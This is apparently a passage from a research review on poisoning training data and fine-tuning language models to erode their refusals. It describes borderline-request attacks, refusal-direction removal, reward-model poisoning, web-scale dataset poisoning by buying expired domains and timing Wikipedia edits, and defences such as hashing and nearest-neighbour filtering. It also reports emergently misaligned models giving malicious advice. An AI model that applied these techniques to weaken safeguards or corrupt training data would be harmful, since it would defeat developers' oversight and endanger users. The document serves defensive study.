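To separate the two conditions, Wang and colleagues inserted one, two or four safety-sensitive words into harmless requests and kept the original harmless answers. They placed the words at the start, at the end or in scattered positions. For a given number of words, all three versions used the same words, so only their position differed.

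The first figure in each cell is the share of training requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused before fine-tuning. The second is the share of 520 harmful requests it complied with after fine-tuning, where any reply without a refusal phrase counts as compliance. Before fine-tuning, it complied with about 1%.

| Position of the words | One word | Two words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100%, 13% | 81%, 9% | 100%, 17% |
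| End | 72%, 9% | 64%, 6% | 94%, 5% |
| Scattered | 33%, 11% | 43%, 32% | 91%, 69% |

With four words, the model initially refused 91% of the requests when the words were scattered and 94% when they were at the end. After fine-tuning, it complied with 69% of harmful requests in the scattered case and 5% in the other. The model can learn to discount words that always come at the end, but scattered words don't allow such a simple rule.

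Across the nine cells, initial refusal was almost unrelated to later compliance (rank correlation 0.10), but among the scattered versions alone, the two rose together. The step from one scattered word to two doesn't fit this account very well, because compliance nearly tripled while initial refusal rose by only ten points. Extra scattered words may also make a narrow rule harder to learn, in which case the number of words affects both conditions.

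Each cell comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 5% and 69% is much less likely to be due to chance. The larger weakness is that Wang and colleagues cannot yet measure, before training, whether a dataset offers the model a shortcut. The one measure they tried gave nearly the same value for every keyword version, so for now the second condition is more useful for explaining results after training than for predicting them.

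### Results on three models

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues reworded whole requests to make the model more likely to refuse them, and again kept the original answers. The reworded requests shared no fixed cue. Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged none of the resulting examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 34.2% of these borderline requests before fine-tuning and 1.9% afterwards.

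A judge model then rated replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The table shows the ratings averaged over three sets of these requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Alpaca examples | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Examples selected by He and colleagues' method | 1.46 | 1.90 | 1.16 |
| Borderline requests with harmless answers | 2.60 | 2.78 | 2.01 |
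| Openly harmful examples | 4.08 | 3.97 | 3.82 |

The borderline requests did more damage than the other harmless data on every model and all three test sets, though they did much less damage than openly harmful examples. The simpler measure, based only on whether a reply contains a refusal phrase, makes the effect look larger. On one test set, 94% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies contained no refusal phrase, but their average rating was only 2.82. Many replies neither refused nor gave full help.

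The comparison with He and colleagues' method is also less decisive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues trained with LoRA, whereas the earlier rates of around 70% came from a different model and training setup. Guo and colleagues' results show how much the training method alone can change the outcome.

A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence for the first condition. Wang and colleagues took 100 harmless requests and wrote four versions of each, keeping the answers identical but making the model more likely to refuse each version than the last. The model initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets. After fine-tuning on each set, its average harm rating was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, compared with 1.00 for the original requests. Each set was again tested in only one run, but the answers, the number of examples and the length of training could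 not have caused the differences.

Wang and colleagues also tried to show that the answers cause the damage by pairing the same borderline requests with refusals. The resulting models complied with no harmful requests, as predicted, but only because they refused most requests of any kind. In a separate test of 200 ordinary requests, one model refused all of them and the other refused 66.5%. Wang and colleagues therefore treat this control as unresolved. The model trained on harmless answers refused 3.5% of the same ordinary requests, close to the original model's 3.0%, so a developer who tested only everyday use would see little change in refusals.

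Their comparison of weight changes adds less evidence. Across all the weights they examined, training on borderline requests changed the model much as ordinary training did. In the 5% of weights where the two differed most, the borderline changes were slightly more similar to those from harmful training than the ordinary changes were, with cosine similarities of 0.13 against 0.04 for one harmful dataset and 0.23 against 0.20 for another.

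### How much of the data has to be borderline?

Wang and colleagues varied the share of borderline requests in a set of 1,000 examples and filled the rest with ordinary Alpaca data. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for longer than in the main experiment.

| Share of borderline requests | Harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase | Average harm rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 30% | 15% | 1.42 |
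| 50% | 15% | 1.40 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.48 |
| 90% | 72% | 2.27 |
| 100% | 94% | 2.47 |

Crafted examples had only a small effect even when they made up half the training data. Most data-poisoning attacks on image classifiers needed 1% or less. An attacker who can slip a few examples into someone else's data would therefore gain little from this method. The risk is greater where one party supplies the whole dataset, as customers of fine-tuning services do.

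Other kinds of harmless data diluted the effect much less. When Wang and colleagues kept all 1,000 borderline requests and added up to 2,000 dialogue summaries or maths problems, compliance stayed between 79% and 96% in seven of the eight mixtures and fell to 56% in the eighth, which had 2,000 maths problems. The average harm rating fell further, to between 1.53 and 2.43.

In the mixtures with 2,000 added examples, borderline requests made up only a third of the data. The same share had produced 15% compliance when the rest of the data came from Alpaca. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary Alpaca requests resemble the borderline ones more closely than summaries or maths problems do. Clarke and colleagues likewise found that, for backdoors, clean data matter more when they involve the same task as the poisoned data. But the Alpaca mixture also contained fewer borderline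 requests, about 300 instead of 1,000, so the two tests don't isolate the cause.

### Why doesn't every cure for over-refusal do this?

To reduce over-refusal, developers train models to answer harmless requests that sound harmful. This would be a poor remedy if it always weakened refusals in general, but several studies suggest that it can work well when the training data also include refusals of harmful requests.

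In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other questions about politics. In their strongest setup, training on refusals alone raised refusals of the manipulative requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. It also raised refusals of the safe requests in the XSTest benchmark, which sound dangerous but are harmless, from 2% to 74%.

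They then added pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful with a refusal and one harmless with an answer. On new pairs, wrongful refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The harmless examples moved the boundary so that the model answered more harmless requests, and the refusal examples kept it refusing most harmful ones.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found a similar trade-off. They took a version of Llama 3 that had no safety training and trained it to refuse harmful requests, adding either about 22,000 Alpaca examples or 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful ones. The model trained with the 248 requests refused 59% of a hard set of harmless requests, compared with nearly 100% for the one trained with Alpaca examples. But it also complied with 2% to 8% of harmful requests across three test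 sets, compared with at most 1.4% for the other model.

Wu and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with safety offset learning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models Wang and colleagues used, on 3,000 harmless requests likely to provoke refusals, and report fewer over-refusals with no loss of safety. The two groups' results may differ partly because of the answers in their training data. GPT-4o wrote Wu and colleagues' answers for those requests, whereas Wang and colleagues reworded their requests but kept the answers to the original wording, which may ignore whatever made the new wording sound harmful. Fine-tuning the same model on each dataset in the same way would help test this explanation.

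### Are borderline requests bridges?

Borderline requests seem to lie between harmful and harmless ones, much as bridging examples lie between two groups. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) plotted the last-layer features of harmful, harmless and wrongly refused requests for several models. The three kinds formed separate clusters, and the wrongly refused requests often lay near the border between safe and unsafe ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that the features of wrongly refused requests overlap with those of malicious requests. Training a model to answer a wrongly refused request therefore puts an "answer" label close to requests that the model refuses.

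Conversely, training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones, especially those most similar to the training requests. Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 on harmful requests paired with refusals, with no harmless examples, then tested it on harmless versions of the same requests. The model refused 95% of the closest versions and 62% of the loosest paraphrases. On a separate set of harmless requests, the ones it refused were also closer in feature space to those harmless versions than the ones it answered were.

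Borderline requests, though, are closer to the single labelled point that moved the boundary on the number line than to bridges in the strict sense. Each request in Wang and colleagues' data comes with its own answer instead of taking a label from its neighbours, and the data contain no chain like Carlini's that leads step by step to a particular harmful request.

Even that comparison is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues measured how likely the model was to refuse a request, not the request's position in feature space. In their keyword test, two sets of requests also had nearly the same refusal rate but very different effects. If borderline requests work as bridges, the harmful requests nearest to them in feature space should change first. If fine-tuning instead lowers every refusal score equally, the least firmly refused requests should change first, regardless of their position. Wang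 and colleagues don't report whether either pattern occurred.

He and colleagues' examples are less clearly bridges between requests. They took each example's features from the end of its answer, so a harmless list may match a harmful one partly because both are lists. They also selected existing examples instead of crafting new ones to fill a gap, although they compare their work with the polytope attacks, which also place training examples near a target in feature space.

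### When narrow harmful data have broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a different effect, in which fine-tuning on harmful data about a narrow subject changes a model's behavior far beyond that subject. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) describes earlier work by Betley and colleagues, in which models trained only to write insecure code went on to express anti-human views and give malicious advice. Training on the risky financial advice in Clarke and colleagues' experiments had a similar effect.

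Gulati and Raval found the same pattern in Gemma3-4B, a small model that accepts pictures and text. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 pictures of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers, then asked it about unrelated pictures. For each question, a judge model scored the worst of three replies for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score rose from about 1 to 71. On questions without pictures it reached only 41, so a text-only test would have missed much of the change.

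A content filter could flag these data, whereas Llama Guard flagged none of the borderline requests. The outcomes also differ. Safety offset learning makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned model can give harmful answers to harmless questions.

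## Are safety-relevant concepts more exposed than others?

Ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, whereas attacks on image classifiers trained from scratch often used 500 crafted images to change the label of one photograph. This difference does not show that refusal is unusually fragile, because the ten examples were openly harmful, made up the whole training set and were used to fine-tune a finished model. Anything else the model had learned late in training might have been just as easy to remove.

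### Refusal rests on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training takes a shortcut by mainly changing the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a model with no safety training usually continues harmlessly after an opening like that. The base Llama-2-7B model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

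Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening. If a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ starts with the token $h_1$, its probability is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by reducing the chance that the model starts one, while the chance that it continues one already begun can stay the same. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their versions without safety training, token by token, and found much larger differences in the first few tokens than in later ones. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful reply 42.1% of the time.

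Fine-tuning can quickly undo such a small change. With 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and 87.9% after six. Qi and colleagues then repeated the attack with a penalty that kept the first five tokens of each reply close to the original model's and only weakly constrained the later ones. The rate reached only 4.6%, which is good evidence that the attack works mainly by changing the first few tokens.

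A model that is likely to start its reply with a refusal can still produce harmful content, though. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a code-writing model on harmful examples. They then examined 32 harmful requests for which the model's probability of refusing at the start of its reply was still at least 90%. For 22 of them, the reply began as a refusal and then turned into harmful content.

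*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why safety training concentrates on the first words of a reply. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, training methods penalise large departures from the original model, and early words strongly influence the rest of the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow.

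Only the first of those reasons concerns refusal, and none depends on the request being harmful. A model taught a formal writing style late in training would face the same penalty. Qi and colleagues connect their finding to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gains most of its knowledge in its initial training and that later training mainly shapes the form of its replies. If that is right, refusal may be the best-studied example of a general weakness in late training.

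### One direction in feature space

A second argument for special exposure is that refusal has a very simple internal control. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's features over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at many layers and positions and kept the difference that worked best. To erase it, they removed the part of every feature list $h$ that pointed along it, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1:

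$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Across 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

If one direction controls refusal, there is a simple way for fine-tuning to lower every refusal score at once, as safety offset learning requires. But Arditi and colleagues also list earlier work that found directions for truth, humour, sentiment and topic, so refusal isn't unusual in having one. Their intervention also requires access to the model's internals. It shows that refusal can be turned off, but gives little evidence about how many training examples that would take.

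The geometry of refusal is more varied than Arditi and colleagues suggested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities, and found that the directions differ. Steering along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones.

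### Crafted examples that pass as honest

Whether a model should explain how to pick a lock depends on the developer's policy and perhaps on who is asking, whereas almost everyone agrees on whether a photograph shows a frog. A reviewer of training data may therefore be unable to tell a crafted borderline example from an honest attempt to reduce over-refusal. Automatic screening did not catch Wang and colleagues' borderline examples either.

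Automatic measures of safety often disagree. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, scored 91,090 replies to harmful requests by looking for refusal phrases and by running Llama Guard. The two scores conflicted on 9,653 replies, more than a tenth, and in most of these Llama Guard rated a reply safe although it contained no refusal phrase. These conflicts are between two tools and don't measure how often careful people would disagree. Showing that safety-relevant concepts are more exposed would also require comparing them with concepts such as spam, sarcasm and hate speech, which have disputed cases too.

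It is also uncertain whether requests that look borderline to people lie near a boundary inside the model. Earlier studies found wrongly refused requests near the boundary between safe and unsafe requests, or among malicious ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that wrongly refused requests overlapped with requests the model answered. That result comes from one layer and one direction, so the findings may differ simply because the studies examined different parts of the model.

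### Does the concept move, or only the behaviour?

A model that stops refusing harmful requests might no longer represent them as harmful, or it might still represent them as harmful and answer anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025).

Zhao and colleagues compared features at two positions, the last word of the user's request and the end of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that follow the request. At the first position, requests tended to group by whether they were harmful, even when the model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the second, they grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues used the first position to compute a harmfulness direction, separate from the refusal direction.

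One experiment tested what the harmfulness and refusal directions do by adding a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing the features along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The second result is weaker than the first. A reader of the online post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" to this question is different from declining to answer it. A push towards refusal-like words could produce "No" regardless of how the model judges the request. It would not produce "Certainly", so this objection does not affect the result for the harmfulness direction.

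Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of harmfulness. Tian and colleagues found something similar in three models they trained on 300 harmful examples. The models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in one test, but a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's features, could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.97. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Because they trained a new probe for each model, their result shows that the information is still present, though it may have changed form.

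Lee and colleagues ran a stricter test. They trained a probe on each original model and applied it, unchanged, after fine-tuning the model on 100 harmful examples. Across six models, the probe's AUC was between 0.750 and 0.995. But in 49 of 72 measurements, its original cut-off between harmful and harmless classified no more than 60% of requests correctly. Fine-tuning had mostly preserved the ranking of the requests but shifted their scores past the cut-off.

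Whether the concept moved therefore depends on how it is defined. The ordering of requests from less to more harmful largely survived, but a boundary at a fixed place in feature space often did not, because the requests had moved relative to it.

Safety training also contributed little to the order that survived harmful fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues found that models without safety training separated the same requests with an AUC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for their safety-trained versions. A classifier that only counted words reached about 0.84, so vocabulary accounts for much of the separation.

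Another of their experiments separates representation from behaviour more cleanly. They repeated the attack with the first 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers frozen, so those layers computed exactly the same features as before for any given prompt. The refusal rate still fell from at least 92% to at most 1%, which shows that the attack did not need to change anything those layers represent about harm.

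The harmfulness signal can also appear after the model has started to answer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. It also found internal signs of harmfulness while models were writing harmful answers, including answers to disguised requests that had produced no such sign at first. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. The disguised requests show that a prompt can suppress the signal, at least temporarily. Poisoned training data might do the same, but fine-tuning on openly harmful answers mostly did not.

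### Is harmful behaviour easier to isolate?

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, come closer to comparing safety with another area, factual knowledge. They looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. Setting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's weights to zero (roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) greatly reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had disabled refusal. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. When the researchers tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, they could not separate it from the model's other abilities.

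Weights found using one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for unrelated types, such as hate speech. The separation was clearer in safety-trained models than in versions without safety training. Across training snapshots of one model, the separation emerged gradually and strengthened once the developer began training on preferences between answers.

This may be the best reason to suspect that safety is different. If safety training concentrates a behaviour in a small set of weights, an attacker might change that behaviour with few side effects, and a developer who checked only general performance would notice little. But Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to remove with full access to the model, while a poisoner controls only some training examples. Facts are also a poor comparison for harmful answers, since a model learns most facts earlier and they cover many subjects. Orgad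 and colleagues say that their control doesn't show that harmfulness is uniquely separable.

### How far does safety training carry over?

If safety training covers only situations close to its examples, many harmful requests may have little protection to begin with. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, give an example of safety training that fails to carry over. They showed five models an image with a harmful question, such as where in a room someone could inject drugs without staff noticing, and asked for the answer either in words or as a location in the image. The image and the intent were the same in both versions. On requests involving direct harm, the models refused 62.9% of the time on average when they had to answer in words and 19.4% when they had to mark a location.

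The effect of further training depended on the form of the examples. Qwen3-VL-8B initially refused 9.7% of the direct-harm requests for a location. After training in which all the refusals were answers in words, it refused only 1.8% of them. After training in which all the refusals were replies to requests for a location, it refused 94.2%, and its refusals in words also rose, from 78.0% to 95.6%. Training on both forms also raised the model's refusals to mark a location from 4.9% to 68.9% for requests that would make a robot cause injury or damage, a subject the training had not included.

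The evidence so far suggests that poor generalisation, which could narrow the effect of a few crafted examples, limits attackers less than developers. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a code model on 300 harmful examples at a time, and found that general harmful requests weakened its refusal to write malicious code even more than harmful coding requests did. One possible reason comes from the online post by Zhao and colleagues, which found that refusal directions vary less across types of risk than harmfulness directions do. Fine-tuning that acts on refusal could therefore affect every type of risk at once. The evidence on installing refusals and the evidence on removing them come from different models and tasks, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

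### Poisoning the model that scores the outputs

Developers often train a separate reward model to predict which of two outputs people would prefer, then train the main model to produce outputs that score well. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates BadReward, an attack that poisons this stage for image generators without falsifying the labels.

Suppose the attacker wants prompts about traffic accidents to produce pictures with blood in them. The attacker makes a good picture of an accident without blood, a poorer one without blood, and one with blood. They then use a feature collision to change the good picture by at most 8 levels per pixel, so that its features approach those of the bloody one. People choosing between the altered picture and the poorer one usually pick the altered one because it looks better, and the reward model learns to score the features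 of blood highly. In a small test with 120 pairs, people preferred the altered picture in 91.7% of pairs and flagged fewer than 1% of the altered pictures as odd.

Duan and colleagues call "traffic accident" a trigger, but ordinary users would type it on their own. The attack is therefore closer to poisoning a topic than to a conventional backdoor. The attacker must know the image encoder, which is often public.

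The experiments covered six combinations of prompt and added content, with 2% of the preference data poisoned each time. The second column of the table shows how often a reward model built on CLIP preferred a picture with the added content, before and after poisoning. The other columns show how often two image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, then drew that content. "Direct" means the generator was trained on the preferences themselves, without a separate reward model.

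| Prompt, added content | Reward model | SDXL, direct | SDXL, reward model | SD 3.5, direct | SD 3.5, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident, blood | 25.8%, 97.6% | 51.6% | 60.9% | 40.6% | 92.6% |
| Attractive lady, black skin | 43.7%, 96.8% | 87.5% | 52.4% | 87.5% | 67.6% |
| CEO, bald | 49.2%, 95.3% | 53.9% | 62.5% | 92.2% | 64.8% |
| Fruit, strawberry | 55.5%, 100% | 78.9% | 85.9% | 96.9% | 89.8% |
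| Cat, anime style | 45.3%, 91.4% | 82.8% | 53.1% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| Old, eyeglasses | 50.8%, 89.8% | 96.9% | 84.4% | 92.2% | 87.5% |

Blood is the only violent content among the six. The clean reward model was biased against it, and the poison overcame that bias. But the generator results don't consistently show that violence is easier to introduce than strawberries. Blood had the highest success rate of the six in one column and the lowest in another. One of the two existing safety filters tested blocked 149 of 159 pictures containing blood, but neither had much effect on the other five kinds of content.

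The reward stage may be exposed for reasons that apply to any concept. Preference data are expensive, so the datasets are small, and many reward models use frozen public encoders, the easiest setting for a feature collision. Training against a reward model can also strengthen a small bias by rewarding it repeatedly, but only if the main model sometimes produces the content to be rewarded. Unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew no anime-style cats in 256 attempts, which probably explains the 2.0% in the table. A model that never produced a certain kind of harmful output might resist this version of the attack in the same way.

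Duan and colleagues also describe earlier attacks on language models' preference data. In one, Rando and colleagues trained a backdoor into a reward model that made the finished chatbot produce prohibited content. Others flip the recorded preferences, so unlike BadReward, they don't keep the labels clean.

### What a fair comparison would look like

None of these studies compares safety concepts with other concepts that match them in rarity, training stage and distance from the boundary. Duan and colleagues gave six concepts equal budgets, but the concepts had different starting points and only one was violent. The Nightshade experiments show that concepts unrelated to safety can also be easy to move, particularly when clean examples are scarce.

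A better experiment would start with a model that has had no safety training and teach it several behaviours at the same late stage, with the same number of examples for each. The behaviours should vary the topic and the kind of response separately, as in this example:

| | Safety topic | Neutral topic |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer | Requests about weapons | Requests about astronomy |
| Adds a fixed element | A warning on replies about medicines | A metric conversion in replies about cooking |

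Researchers would need to match each safety topic with a neutral topic that is about as common in the original training text, counting related topics. The model should follow the rules for both topics equally reliably before the attack. For each pair, the researchers would train a linear probe to separate requests that get the trained response from those that don't, and choose test requests at similar distances from the probe's boundary.

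The attack would then use honest answers to harmless requests that fall just outside each topic but that the model wrongly treats as inside it, such as questions about kitchen knives for the weapons rule and about starfish for the astronomy rule. Both topics would get the same numbers of crafted examples, say 10, 30, 100 and 300, mixed into the same ordinary data. Reviewers should find the two sets equally acceptable, because one of the disputed questions is whether the examples for one topic look more honest than those for the other.

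Let $n_{\text{safety}}$ and $n_{\text{neutral}}$ be the numbers of crafted examples needed to change the model's response to half of the test requests. The result for each pair is the ratio

$$R = \frac{n_{\text{neutral}}}{n_{\text{safety}}}$$

If $R$ is usually well above 1, safety topics are easier to move even after matching. If $R$ stays near 1, but the two behaviours that involve declining both move more easily than the two that add something, then refusal is easier to move whatever the topic. If all four move about equally, late training is the more likely explanation. A few pairs would not be enough to tell, because results vary so much between targets. If $R$ typically varied by a factor of two from pair to pair, it would take about two dozen pairs to reliably detect an average ratio of 1.5.

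The researchers would have to measure internal representation separately from behaviour. As in the study by Lee and colleagues, they could train a probe before the attack, keep it fixed, and report how well it still orders the requests and how many have crossed its old cut-off. They would also need to run the probe on the original model and compare it with a simple word-counting classifier. Otherwise they might attribute to late training a distinction that the model had already learned, or that can be detected from the wording of the requests alone. Finally, they could ask the attacked model directly whether a request concerns weapons or astronomy. If it still answers correctly but no longer follows its rule, the attack has changed only how the model responds to the concept.

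## How well can crafted examples be caught or undone?

A developer can keep a crafted example out of the dataset, filter it out before training, limit its influence during training, or try to remove its effect with further training afterwards.

### Who can add data?

Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, without the images themselves, because storing and sharing hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after someone compiled the list. By then some website owners have let their domain names lapse, and anyone who buys one can serve different pictures from the old addresses.

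In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of such datasets an attacker could control by buying the domains that hosted their content. Domains costing $60 a year would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 images. On the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of compilation, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000.

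An attacker who buys a domain controls its pictures but not the captions, so they have to find domains whose captions already contain the right words. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP-style model. The attack made the model give a chosen photograph the attacker's label 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a harmless image worked more than 90% of the time.

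Wikipedia is open to a different attack. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month, and a snapshot keeps whatever an article contains when it is copied. Wikipedia copies its articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict to within about an hour when it will copy a given article. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could get into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expect blocked accounts and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below that figure.

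An attacker can also post comments on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment would end up in a language model's training text. They scanned about 182,000 web pages and found comments on 3.4%. When they swapped in their own text on stored copies of those pages, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the usual quality filters. The chance for a random page is therefore

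$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about one in 750. To place 250 documents, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The true number could be higher, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites and some sites block automated comments.

### Checks at collection

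Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash with each web address to detect pictures that attackers have swapped in through expired domains. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes even slightly. The developer discards any picture whose hash no longer matches. Six datasets adopted this check, but it also discards many harmless pictures, because websites resize and re-encode them. Of 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft malicious pictures that still match.

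A matching hash shows only that a picture hasn't changed since someone indexed it, so it doesn't protect against pictures crafted before then, like the ones Shafahi and colleagues imagined an attacker leaving online for a bot to collect.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. If moderators caught vandalism at their average speed, this would protect about 89.5% of articles from a single malicious edit. Wikipedia could also delay the release of each snapshot and apply trusted corrections first. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. Both measures depend on moderators recognising an edit as malicious. Carlini and colleagues concede that changes that look valid to a reviewer could get through, and clean-label examples are designed to look valid.

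Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. In their tests, having a language model reword the text first removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison two datasets. They searched for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed, and found nothing malicious.

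Poison Fountain, a more recent public attempt launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead AI companies' crawlers to a nearly endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers want to damage AI models in general rather than change a particular answer. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, wrote that it was not yet clear how many websites would take part or whether companies could easily filter out the bad code. No measurement of the project's effect seems to have been published since. Halder and colleagues found that general damage grows with the share of corrupted text, so the project would probably need a great many websites to make a difference.

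Other groups post false claims for chatbots to repeat. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to falsely state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

A false web page can cause an incident like this without being in the training data. A search assistant retrieves pages and summarises them when someone asks a question, so a false page can change the answer while the model's weights stay the same. The error should disappear once the page is removed. Poisoned training data change the weights, so the error would persist with search switched off. Unless someone tests the model with search off, a false search summary is not evidence that anyone has moved a boundary inside the model.

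### Filtering by nearest neighbours

A feature collision puts an image labelled "frog" among airplanes in feature space. The label looks right to a person but disagrees with the labels around it. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, built a filter on this mismatch. It works as follows:

1. Run every training example through an already trained network and record its features.
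2. For each example, find the $k$ other examples with the closest features.
3. Find the most common label among those $k$ neighbours.
4. Discard the example if its own label is different.

On CIFAR-10, the filter caught 799 of 800 feature-collision images and discarded 0.6% of the clean ones. It caught all 510 images from the convex polytope attack and discarded 4.3% of the clean ones. None of the attacks worked after filtering, though all had worked without it. A simpler filter, which removed the examples furthest from the average of their class, caught only 395 of the 800 collision images. It caught 509 of the 510 polytope images but discarded 9.1% of the clean data.

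The choice of $k$ matters because crafted images can be each other's neighbours. If five crafted frogs surround one airplane, each has up to four others close by, so if the filter checks only three neighbours, all three may be frogs. When $k$ is more than twice the number of crafted images, they can't be a majority of the neighbours. The developer doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the size of the largest class. Much larger values remove too many clean examples and lower the model's accuracy.

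The filter can also fail when the target's class is rare, because too few airplanes may be near the crafted frogs to outvote them. In the tests, protection weakened once the target's class was less than about 70% as large as the others. Duplicating that class's examples until all the classes were the same size fixed this.

A more serious limitation is that the developer needs a trustworthy feature space. In these experiments, the network that computed the features had already trained on clean images. A developer who trains from scratch on untrusted data has no such network. Peri and colleagues also acknowledge that the filter may do worse when crafted examples don't lie among the target's class. MetaPoison's images, for example, were neither near their target nor among its class.

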